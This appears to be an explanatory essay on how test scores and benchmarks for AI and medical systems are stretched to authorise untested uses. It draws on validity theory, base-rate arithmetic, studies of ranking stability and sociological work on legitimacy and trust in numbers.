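# How evaluation scores come to authorise uses that were never tested

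## Test scores and the decisions that rest on them

An evaluation score is the reported result of a test, such as an accuracy of 88 per cent, a place in a ranking or a pass on a safety threshold. It describes how a system did once, on particular data, with particular people and settings. Armies, regulators, police forces and technology companies also treat such scores as grounds for authorising a system, which means deciding, by law, contract or internal order, that someone may buy, release or use it. The use they approve often differs from the test. For example, a hospital buys a program that did well on another hospital's patients, or police run face-matching software on stills from a street camera after it did well on clear portraits.

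Two terms help compare a test with a use. Test conditions are the task, data, people, settings and scoring rule used to obtain the score. Conditions of use are the same features where the system is deployed.

The problem is older than AI, but AI has drawn much new attention to it. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues collected about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that deal mainly with the weaknesses of AI benchmarks. More than half appeared in 2023 or later.

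### Tests and benchmarks

In *Put to the test* (2020), the sociologists Marres and Stark define a test as an "orchestrated attempt to reveal" what something is like or can do, when people may not know this yet. Drug trials, pregnancy tests and planetary probes all fit the definition. Someone has to orchestrate the test by choosing what the system will face and what will count as doing well. Marres and Stark say that people test because they cannot know things in general or in advance, and have to establish each thing's attributes case by case. It is therefore a little odd to read a test result as general knowledge.

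Marres and Stark are less interested in test results than in what follows from them. In one of their examples, the British Home Office decided to revoke the visas of tens of thousands of students for alleged cheating in an English test, relying on an analysis by the private company that provided the test. Marres and Stark call that analysis spurious.

A benchmark is a test that people repeat on many systems to compare them. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) gives a definition with four parts, which Eriksson and colleagues build on. The task is a particular problem, such as naming the object in a photograph. The data are the test cases, typically inputs paired with the answers the makers want. The scoring rule, or metric, turns right and wrong answers into a single number. The ranking, or leaderboard, orders systems by that number,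 and researchers call the top one "state of the art". In practice the data define the task, so "object recognition" on a benchmark means recognising the objects in that benchmark's pictures, under the labels that somebody gave them.

In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, set out a new programme for testing models (NIST, 2026). Developers can choose to have their models tested on blind data, with common metrics and scoring, in a closed environment that reduces the risk that a model has trained on the answers.

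According to Raji and colleagues, buyers used benchmarks to choose computers before anyone used them to compare learning algorithms. The Standard EDP Reports of 1962 compared machines from different vendors on set tasks, so buyers did not have to weigh every feature of every machine. By 1976 the US government was using libraries of mock programs when it bought computer systems. The programs covered tasks such as file management and word processing, which were at least meant to match the office work the systems would be used for.

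In the 1980s Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, brought a similar discipline to speech recognition and machine translation. Under the Common Task Framework, competitors trained their programs on the same public data and submitted them to a referee for scoring. Face recognition followed in 1993 with a US programme called FERET. Before FERET, researchers had reported results on a shared set of images for only a few algorithms, so nobody could make an informed comparison.

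Raji and colleagues object to how researchers came to treat ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language exercises, as measures of vision or language understanding in general. They accept benchmarks for narrow, practical tasks. The title of their paper comes from a Sesame Street book about a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, but where the visit ends at a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outdoors.

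*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that leaderboard rank also correlates with commercial adoption. It analyses a leaderboard built from many datasets as an election, with datasets as voters, models as candidates, and training on the test data as bribery. The correlation does not prove that customers buy by rank, since a model's quality might explain both its rank and its sales. Developers still behave as if rank matters. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark.

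### The basic measures

Many evaluation scores are calculated by counting four kinds of outcome. In an invented example, a railway company tests a program that looks for cracks in photographs of 100 welds. Engineers then cut the welds open and find that 20 have cracks and 80 are sound.

| | Cracked | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| No alert | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

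Accuracy is the share of all welds that the program classified correctly, 16 cracked and 72 sound out of 100, or 88 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of cracked welds that triggered an alert, 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent. Specificity is the share of sound welds that did not trigger an alert, 72 out of 80, or 90 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of sound welds that did, 8 out of 80, or 10 per cent.

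The base rate is the share of cases that truly have the property in question, here 20 per cent. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 16 out of 24, or about 67 per cent. People often confuse it with sensitivity, which is the share of cracked welds that trigger an alert. An inspector on the track knows which welds triggered an alert, but cannot know which are cracked without cutting them open.

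The engineers set the base rate in the table when they chose these 100 welds. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* notes that medical researchers also set the share of sick people in a study by choosing whom to include, and that budget or convenience may drive the choice. The share among real patients can be quite different, and positive predictive value changes with it.

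The figures in the table also depend on a choice of threshold. Programs of this kind usually give each case a score and raise an alert when it exceeds the operating threshold. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect of changing the threshold, using a study by Aminsharifi and colleagues of 2,162 men who had prostate biopsies. The test was PSA density, the blood level of the protein PSA divided by the volume of the prostate. For the same men and blood samples, a threshold of 0.05 caught 99.6 per cent of the men with clinically significant cancer but correctly cleared only 3 per cent of the men without it. At 0.08 the figures were 98 and 16 per cent, and at 0.15 they were 72 and 57 per cent.

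The best threshold depends on what the doctor wants to use the test for. At 0.08, the test classified 752 of the 2,162 men correctly, or roughly 35 per cent. Telling every man that he had no significant cancer would have been right 77 per cent of the time. But the researchers had chosen the threshold to make a negative result trustworthy, and only 10 of the 273 men the test cleared had significant cancer. A doctor who hopes to spare some men a biopsy while missing very few cancers could sensibly prefer the test despite its lower accuracy.

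### Measuring, claiming and authorising

In the weld example, an engineer measures the program's performance by comparing its alerts with the opened welds and recording that it got 88 of 100 right. The vendor then claims in a brochure that the program detects cracks with 88 per cent accuracy, without mentioning the photographs, the threshold or the base rate. Finally, the head of maintenance authorises crews to skip every weld that raised no alert. That decision depends on whether the railway can tolerate cracked welds like the four that the program missed, which neither the engineer nor the vendor had to consider.

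An engineer may miscount a model's correct answers. Or the count may be right and the claim based on it too broad, even when the claim sounds like a restatement of the count. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's statisticians compared language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, and found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. So the same answers can give good support for "A beat B on these questions" but not for "A is better than B at questions like these." The validity of a stated reading or use of a score is the degree to which evidence supports it.

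An authorisation can be wrong even when the number and the claim behind it are correct. The railway's program might be excellent, but it would still be foolish to skip the welds if one missed crack can derail a train. Conversely, the prostate test's accuracy looks poor but could support a reasonable decision.

Standards bodies and governments formally call the later two acts attestation and authorisation. The international standard ISO/IEC 17000, which the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X reproduces in its *Attestation*, defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that specified requirements have been demonstrated to be met. A note adds that this assurance is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee. Authorisation also involves accepting risk. For US federal information systems, NIST's glossary entry *security authorization to operate* describes an official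 management decision by a senior official to let a system operate and to "explicitly accept the risk" to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the country. Because a score cannot accept a risk, authorisation needs an official whom others can later hold to that decision.

In practice, the three acts often appear in one document. Sometimes the law links them. Eriksson and colleagues list provisions of the European Union's AI Act under which they expect benchmarks to help show that high-risk systems are accurate and robust enough, and to help decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk. Elsewhere the reason is limited resources. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NIST expects good evaluations to inform decisions about buying and deploying AI. It recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise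 or resources, while granting that they cannot meet every objective. This is a fair case for automated benchmarks, but a slightly worrying one, because an organisation short of expertise is badly placed to notice what a benchmark left out.

Unsettled vocabulary adds to the problem. When NIST published its draft method for assessing AI systems, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, in August 2026, it was still asking the public for comments on how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

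### Four kinds of decision

States that have joined the first Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon. Each state carries out this legal review itself. Government lawyers and technical staff examine the weapon's design, its intended use and test results such as accuracy. Officials can object, but outsiders seldom see the review.

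The US Food and Drug Administration clears many medical devices because their manufacturers have shown them to be substantially equivalent to devices already on the market, called predicate devices. The evidence consists of laboratory measurements and sometimes clinical data. The agency's reviewers can ask for more evidence or refuse clearance. Doctors and patients mostly contribute afterwards, by reporting problems.

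No single body approves police software. A police force, or the city that funds it, decides whether to adopt a program that forecasts crime or matches faces, and may base its decision on the vendor's figures, an official test or a local trial. Auditors, councillors, courts and residents can object, but often only after officers have started using the program.

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and the company that built it largely decides when to release it. The company tests the model for dangerous abilities, sometimes with outside evaluators, and publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, limits and safeguards. Staff and evaluators can object before the release as far as the company lets them. Most other people first read the card once the model is out.

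Defence ministries, AI companies, the Food and Drug Administration and city councils all have to decide about uses that no test has fully covered, since nobody can test a device on every future patient or a camera on every street. A ministry that reviews its own weapon and a company that releases its own model are approving something they already want, while the Food and Drug Administration has no product to sell and a city council may not want the software at all. On what basis do they all apply a test score to uses that were not tested?

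## What a score supports by itself

By itself, a score supports a statement about the test: this system got this share of these cases right under this scoring rule. Any larger conclusion needs help from outside the test. The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put this in a short formula:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

F is a set of models, and M(F) is their scores. I is the inference somebody wants to draw from those scores, and A is the set of added assumptions the inference requires. People who quote scores seldom mention A, and the railway vendor's brochure also left it out.

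The idea comes from educational and psychological testing, where researchers have long argued over what validity belongs to. On one view it belongs to the test, so an intelligence test is valid if intelligence causes the scores. On the other view, which the testing theorist Michael Kane set out in 2013, validity belongs to a particular reading or use of a score. A maths exam might then be valid for placing pupils in a class but not for choosing pilots. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the two views are compatible, but they follow Kane. Like him, they state the intended inference, list the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. They also borrow his comparison of the argument to a bridge, which can collapse if a single span fails.

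The work of Samuel Messick, an earlier theorist, matters most for abstract traits such as intelligence or mathematical reasoning, which nobody can measure directly. Testing researchers call such a trait a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about it. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite Messick on the need to check that scores correlate with related measures and not with unrelated ones. They also repeat his warning that irrelevant influences are hard to detect because they can raise or lower a score. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) draw on Messick to add that validity also depends on what happens when people act on a claim based on the score.

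### From the test cases to new ones

The most modest inference is that a system will do about as well on new cases from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka call it generalisation. It starts from the empirical error, which is the average penalty on the test cases:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

D_e is the test data, and |D_e| is the number of cases in it. For each case x_i, ℓ is the penalty for any difference between the system's answer f(x_i) and the right answer y_i. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the railway's program has an empirical error of 12 in 100, or 0.12.

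What the railway wants to know is the expected error, the average penalty over all the welds that the same source could ever supply:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Nobody can observe this quantity, but the empirical error is a good estimate of it if the test cases are independent of the model (which rules out training on them), are drawn independently from a single, unchanging source, and are numerous enough. With 100 welds, the usual 95 per cent margin around an accuracy of 88 per cent is about six points either way, and with 10,000 it is about 0.6 points. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For instance, developers who have adjusted their models after seeing earlier results on the same test may still get an informative score, but they need more test cases to be as sure of it.

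Nobody can test the second condition directly, and it is easy to break by accident. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set of photographs, following the original method of collection. Models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new pictures. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had gathered the images. The gap was smaller for newer and more accurate models, whereas it should have been larger if years of competition had fitted the models to the old test. Recht and colleagues missed the original source slightly even though they were trying to copy it, and a hospital or police force that buys a finished program has not tried to match its cases to the test data.

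### From a score to a permission

A transfer assumption is a claim that the test conditions and the conditions of use are alike in the ways that affect the result. Suppose a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease classifies 95 per cent of its test photographs correctly. Clinics in another region want to use it to choose which patients see a specialist. Justifying that use from the score takes several steps.

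| Statement | Transfer assumption |
|---|---|
| The program scored 95 per cent on this test. | None, if the labels and the count are right. |
| It would score about 95 per cent on new photographs from the same source. | The program had not seen the test photographs, which were independent draws from that source and numerous enough. |
| It would score about 95 per cent on our photographs. | Our cameras, staff and patients differ from those in the test in no way that changes the error rate. |
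| It detects diabetic eye disease. | The labels stand for the disease, the photographs cover its forms, and the scoring rule reflects the errors that matter. |
| It may be used here to choose who sees a specialist. | The rule serves the clinics' goal at an acceptable cost, is fair to different groups of patients and does no wider harm to the service. |

The rows after the first follow the steps that Freiesleben and Zezulka call generalisation, extrapolation, conceptualisation and decision. They describe extrapolation as a step from one benchmark to other relevant benchmarks. The clinics' own photographs are in effect another benchmark, which nobody has assembled yet. Kane treats extrapolation and conceptualisation together, but Freiesleben and Zezulka separate them, partly because they need different kinds of evidence. The clinics can check the third row by labelling a few hundred of their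 own photographs, while the fourth needs an argument about what the disease is and how it shows. The conditions for the decision come from Kane.

Real eye-screening programs do fairly well on the fourth row. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, discuss a 2016 study by Gulshan and colleagues in which a program showed high sensitivity and specificity against ophthalmologists' judgement. They accept that the program detects diabetic retinopathy, because the disease leaves visible signs in the retina and has a clinical definition. In their view, this does not settle whether a particular clinic should use the program to guide referral or treatment, since image quality and patients vary.

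Their example from hiring goes wrong earlier. A program accurately forecasts how long employees stay in a job. An employer reads a short forecast as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence, and turns the applicant down. But people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers, so even a perfect forecast would not measure diligence. Mukundan and colleagues give the mathematical reason. Let o be everything on record and z a hidden trait. Then any account of how the two are related, written q(z | o), gives a joint distribution

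$$p_q(o, z) = p(o)\, q(z \mid o)$$

that fits the records exactly as well as any other. If a health office has 100 recorded infections, there may have been 200 infections of which doctors caught half, or 1,000 of which they caught a tenth. More records of the same kind will never settle which. The office needs a different kind of evidence, such as blood tests on a random sample of residents.

A test can lose much of its validity through several losses that would each be tolerable alone. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) models this for tests of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. These tests often use simulated users and automated scoring. If a test loses 30 per cent of its validity when its makers write the tasks, 20 per cent in the simulation and 25 per cent in the scoring, it keeps 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42 per cent. This figure is an illustration,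 because Caban presents the multiplication as a heuristic, not a theorem, and could not put a figure on the scoring stage for any of the five benchmark set-ups in the study. But the failures behind it do occur. In one set of airline booking tasks, agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent.

### One accuracy, two base rates

Suppose the clinics' cameras, staff and forms of the disease match those in the test perfectly, and only the base rate differs. The program has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95 per cent, and each of two regions screens 10,000 people.

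| | Base rate 20 per cent | Base rate 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 2,000 | 100 |
| True alerts | 1,900 | 95 |
| False alerts | 400 | 495 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 83 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Accuracy | 95 per cent | 95 per cent |

In the first region, an alert means that the patient very probably has the disease. In the second, five alerts out of six are wrong, because 5 per cent of 9,900 healthy people is far more than 95 per cent of 100 sick ones. With b for the base rate, the positive predictive value is

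$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times b}{\text{sensitivity} \times b + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - b)}$$

while accuracy is sensitivity × b + specificity × (1 − b). When sensitivity and specificity are equal, as here, b drops out of the second expression. The accuracy in the brochure therefore stays put while the figure that matters to a doctor looking at an alert falls from 83 to 16 per cent.

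The second region may still have good reason to use the program. It would send 590 people for a further examination, including 95 of the 100 who are ill, and only five of the 9,410 people it cleared would have the disease. If the further examination is cheap and harmless, the program is worth using. If an alert led straight to surgery, or in another field to an arrest, the 495 false alerts would be hard to defend. The score is the same in each case, and only the last row of the chain differs.

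A mismatch in base rates is also the easiest to correct, since anyone who knows the local rate can redo the calculation. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, but they may change, for example if most cases in a region with few sick people are early ones that are harder to spot.

### What the makers of benchmarks check

The makers of a test are well placed to supply some of the missing assumptions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often they do so for tests of large language models. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search for language model benchmarks left 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers then chose 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

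Most of the articles, 78.2 per cent, defined what they were trying to measure, although nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. 12.3 per cent took all their test items from data that happened to be available, and another 27 per cent took some of them from such data. Convenient data can have hidden restrictions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how well the model handles problems with larger numbers.

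Only 16 per cent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These methods help show whether results on the test cases would hold for new cases of the same kind, which is the simplest inference from a score. Without them, a reported lead of one system over another could be due to chance, as the Oxford Internet Institute warned in *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025). About half (53.4 per cent) offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31.2 per cent compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

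These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Even so, reviewer error could not plausibly turn 16 per cent into a majority. The review covers only published benchmarks, not the private tests that companies run before a release.

A benchmark can be carefully made and still carry too much weight. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford brief for policymakers, take GPQA as their example. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so hard that experts with PhDs get only 65 per cent right. The brief considers three claims that a high score might support:

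- The model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences.
- It can accurately answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields.
- It has general reasoning abilities that reach beyond current human specialisms.

Salaudeen and colleagues find the first claim mostly supported. The second needs more evidence, such as results on medical and engineering questions and on questions where the model has to write its own answers. They find the third largely unsupported, because the test includes no logical puzzles or philosophical arguments and nobody has shown that GPQA scores correlate with success on them. They call their scoring subjective, and another panel might rate the second claim higher. A model may well have the broad ability, but the evidence for it has to come from somewhere other than GPQA.

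Raji and colleagues object to claims like the third. Freiesleben and Zezulka are more permissive about benchmarks of general ability. People use language models for too many jobs to test each one, so a sound measure of a general ability would be useful. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask researchers to first state a theory of the ability and then use test items that the theory connects to it, and they admit that this is hard to do.

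### Does this demand too much?

A serious objection is that every use goes beyond its test. None of the clinics' patients were in the test set, the cameras have aged since, and a critic could list such differences indefinitely. If every difference counts against the score, no score supports any use, and by the same reasoning people should stop relying on crash tests and driving exams.

Kane's approach avoids the objection because it does not forbid every inference beyond the test. It takes account of relevant differences, treats validity as a matter of degree, and calls for a narrower inference when a condition fails. *Measurement to Meaning*, by Salaudeen and colleagues, adds that more evidence is needed as the gap between the test and the claim widens. Success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can do textbook linear algebra, since the two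 draw on similar techniques. It is much weaker evidence of expert human reasoning, which also takes common sense and an awareness of one's own thinking. Crash tests meet this standard fairly well, because engineers understand why a car's speed matters and its colour does not, and can compare their results with real accidents.

Freiesleben and Zezulka show how a score can support a narrow conclusion when it can't support a broad one. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out, using a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families for 15 years. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models reached 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that, with the data usually available, such predictions are very likely to be poor,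 particularly for young and marginalised people, which is useful to know for an official considering buying a program to make them. Concluding that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable would require assuming that the data were adequate, and conclusions from low scores depend on such assumptions as much as conclusions from high ones do. The survey had far more variables than families, and it missed things that mattered. One girl did better at school than the models predicted, and later interviews traced this to a strong circle of support outside her immediate family, which the survey had not recorded.

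Part of the objection still holds. Someone has to decide in advance which differences are relevant, and may overlook the one that matters most. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube. Such a model could do very well on a test set drawn from the same images but miss undiagnosed patients, who need it most. A hospital would not have learned to check for tubes from a general theory of validity, but a trial on its own undiagnosed patients might have revealed the problem.

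The objection also has some force when the alternative to the score is unaided judgement. Mukundan and colleagues point out that an employer who replaces a program with interviews still needs to validate the interviews. An institution can fairly ask whether the score is better supported than what it would otherwise use. That will often be a more sensible standard than the full list of conditions, and an easier one to meet.

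### When rankings carry over

An institution could also make the weaker assumption that the system which came first in the test will be the best one in its own setting, without assuming that it will score 95 per cent there. For image recognition, the evidence for this is surprisingly strong. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset of the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 pictures each, but otherwise as unlike it as they could. They deliberately chose unrelated classes and used software instead of human annotators to match pictures to labels. They then trained nine well-known model designs on it from scratch, and the nine finished in the same order as on ImageNet. Their scores were lower, ranging from about 40 to 60 per cent, compared with about 57 to 85 per cent on ImageNet. Hardt concludes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings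 are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

This result helps researchers more than buyers, because Salaudeen and Hardt trained each design afresh on the new data, whereas a hospital usually buys a model already trained on patients elsewhere. Finished models do keep their order under milder changes. On one of the test sets that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, none of the 13 best models moved by more than one place. But a ranking cannot show whether the top model is good enough to use, and the top model on ImageNot still got about two in five pictures wrong.

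Language models rank less consistently across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ran 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks typically put about three pairs in four in the same order. Agreement was hardly higher between benchmarks within one subject, at 0.55 for mathematics. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it, the average rose to 0.76. It seems that much of the disagreement came from differences in how well the models' earlier training had prepared them for a given test. A company that plans to train a model further on its own task can therefore put more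 trust in rankings made after equal preparation, but this doesn't help a company that will use the model without further training. The models in the study had at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Later results are mixed on whether model rankings hold when the test changes. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 language models as judges of other models' answers on three benchmarks. Ten of them moved by at least four places between one benchmark and another, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th to 19th. Rewording the questions can also change rankings. In experiments with seven small models, *Position* (2025) reports that natural rewording reversed the order of two pairs of models on one task. By contrast, *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models forecast the effects of changes inside companies, reports that its ranking of 12 models was similar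 to their ranking on real changes. The rank correlation was 0.92 out of a maximum of 1, and the same five models led both lists. This is close to the evidence a buyer would want, but there is not much of it. The interval for the correlation runs from 0.50 to 0.92, and leaving out two changes at US banks lowers the correlation to 0.73.

High agreement between two tests may also be weak evidence that they measure the same thing. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of whether translated tests can replace tests written in the local language, notes that strong models tend to do well on many benchmarks. Two tests can therefore rank models similarly even if they measure different abilities, just as a school's best pupils in French may also be its best in chemistry.

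The hardest cases involve shortcuts like the chest tube. Researchers often find that models which do better on familiar data also do better on new data, a pattern they call "accuracy on the line" because the results fall along a line when plotted. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, dispute the view, encouraged by this pattern, that shortcuts rarely matter much in practice. They show that new data can reveal whether a model depends on a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there or works in reverse. On such data, the line should disappear. Yet most of the leading datasets for testing robustness still show it, which suggests that they don't test whether models depend on shortcuts. Methods for predicting how a model will do on new data may not help either, since *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that current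 ones fail where such misleading correlations are strong.

An average can also hide the problem. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used datasets for groups of new cases in which models with higher accuracy on the familiar data did worse. They found such groups, some containing more than half of the new data. Anyone who searches through enough groups will find some exceptions, so it matters that some of these groups were large and that their members shared recognisable features. If a clinic's patients resembled such a group, picking the model at the top of the leaderboard would be worse than picking one at random.

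## Why institutions accept numbers as grounds for a decision

A clinic may buy the program at the top of a leaderboard, even if nobody has tested it on patients like the clinic's own, because the score makes the purchase easier to justify. The manager who signs the order will have to explain it to the doctors, the board and perhaps a patient's lawyer. All of them can understand that the program came first in a published test. They may be less impressed to hear that the manager tried it for a month and liked it, even if that trial was better evidence.

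### Legitimacy and validity

Sociologists call this kind of acceptance legitimacy. Most use the definition in Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995): "a generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the standards of "some socially constructed system of norms, values, beliefs, and definitions". Legitimacy therefore depends on an audience, and Suchman distinguishes three kinds by the audience's reasons for accepting something. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, as when a finance office accepts a program because it saves money. Moral legitimacy rests on approval, as when patients accept the program because they think the hospital chose it fairly. Cognitive legitimacy rests on familiarity, so the choice makes sense to people and they take it for granted.

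*Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a survey that Suchman co-wrote, illustrates cognitive legitimacy with a 1960s saying that nobody ever lost their job by buying IBM. IBM was the accepted standard, so only a buyer who chose another company had to give reasons. Deephouse and colleagues also consider organisations that people accept without examining more secure than those that people have recently examined and found proper. If that holds for tests too, a widely used benchmark that nobody checks protects a buyer better than one that experts have just audited.

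Legitimacy differs from validity, which depends on evidence and not on who accepts the score. It also differs from reliability, the degree to which repeating a test gives the same result. A bathroom scale that adds two kilos every morning is reliable, even though its readings are wrong. Legitimacy is not the same as legality, because people may think a lawful decision improper. It is also distinct from trust, which is a willingness to depend on somebody without checking. A city council that doesn't trust its police chief can still accept the chief's purchase because the chief followed the procurement rules.

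A valid score may lack legitimacy. Suppose a program marks school essays and agrees with experienced examiners as often as they agree with each other. That is decent evidence for using its marks, but parents may still reject a grade for an essay that no teacher has read. People can also accept a score of doubtful validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for hateful and toxic language that relies on an automated rating service called Perspective API. The rating service has known biases and conceptual flaws, but the benchmark became the standard measure of toxicity, and researchers built it into larger sets of tests for responsible AI.

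### Numbers as an answer to distrust

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter explained why officials came to rely on calculation. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, gives a shorter version. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Officials decide on behalf of outsiders who do not know them and may suspect them.
2. To a suspicious outsider, an official's personal judgement is hard to tell from favouritism or whim.
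3. A calculation under fixed, public rules leaves the official less room for discretion, which gives outsiders less to suspect.
4. Officials in a weak or exposed position therefore turn to numbers, while officials with secure standing can go on using their judgement.

For each of these steps, the numbers only have to be hard to manipulate, or look as if they are. They don't have to be correct. Porter's plainest example is income tax. Nobody has found a formula for each citizen's fair share, and a board of experts might well set fairer amounts than the tax code does. But the experts' decisions would vary from place to place, and citizens would soon suspect the experts of abusing their power.

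Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which planned dams, waterways and flood defences. His chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* reports that early in the twentieth century people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so it had little need for standard methods. Then a law of 1936 barred any flood-control project unless the Corps found that its benefits would exceed its costs. Spending and opposition both rose sharply. Electricity companies disliked competition from public dams, and railways disliked subsidised canals. They won few of their fights with the Corps, but their representatives at congressional hearings made it explain its sampling methods, its freight forecasts and its assumptions about interest rates.

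The US Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits the basis for choosing between them, but each agency measured benefits in its own way, and the two methods gave contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. To avoid another, the agencies moved towards uniform methods and brought in academic economists to apply them. Engineers had been using cost–benefit analysis before the economists arrived, as Porter (2007) points out in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*.

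British actuaries escaped a similar demand for rules. *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's 1997 review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how they and the accountants deflected the Victorian government's attempts to standardise insurance firms' accounts, even after serious scandals. They argued that the public should rely on their skill and that too much openness would cause needless alarm. French state engineers calculated the costs and benefits of canals and railways, but in Porter's account they had enough standing to treat the figures as an aid to judgement. However, the 2024 blog post *book review trust in numbers* groups them with the US Army engineers as experts whose judgement alone could not settle which projects to fund, because the political pressure was too strong.

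The comparison supports Porter's argument but doesn't prove it, since Britain, France and the United States differed in many ways besides trust. The American case also shows that numbers can gain authority even when politics still influences decisions. The congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and seldom looked closely at its calculations. The case shows fairly clearly that when powerful opponents attacked the numbers, the agencies wrote more detailed rules for calculating them instead of going back to relying on judgement.

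Porter's argument implies that evaluation scores will matter most where outsiders can attack an approval and officials lack the personal standing to defend it. A medical regulator would therefore be expected to rely on measured results more than a defence ministry that reviews its own weapons out of public view. Porter makes this point about American drug regulators, who needed objective tools because others could hardly tell their discretion from arbitrariness.

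### Procedures that reassure

Researchers kept finding that daily work in organisations did not follow their elaborate official procedures. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) suggest that organisations adopt many procedures because society believes a proper organisation should have them. They call such beliefs myths, meaning that people take them for granted, not that they are false. Their examples include techniques for personnel selection, accounting and data processing. Using such a technique, whatever its effect on the work, "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence."

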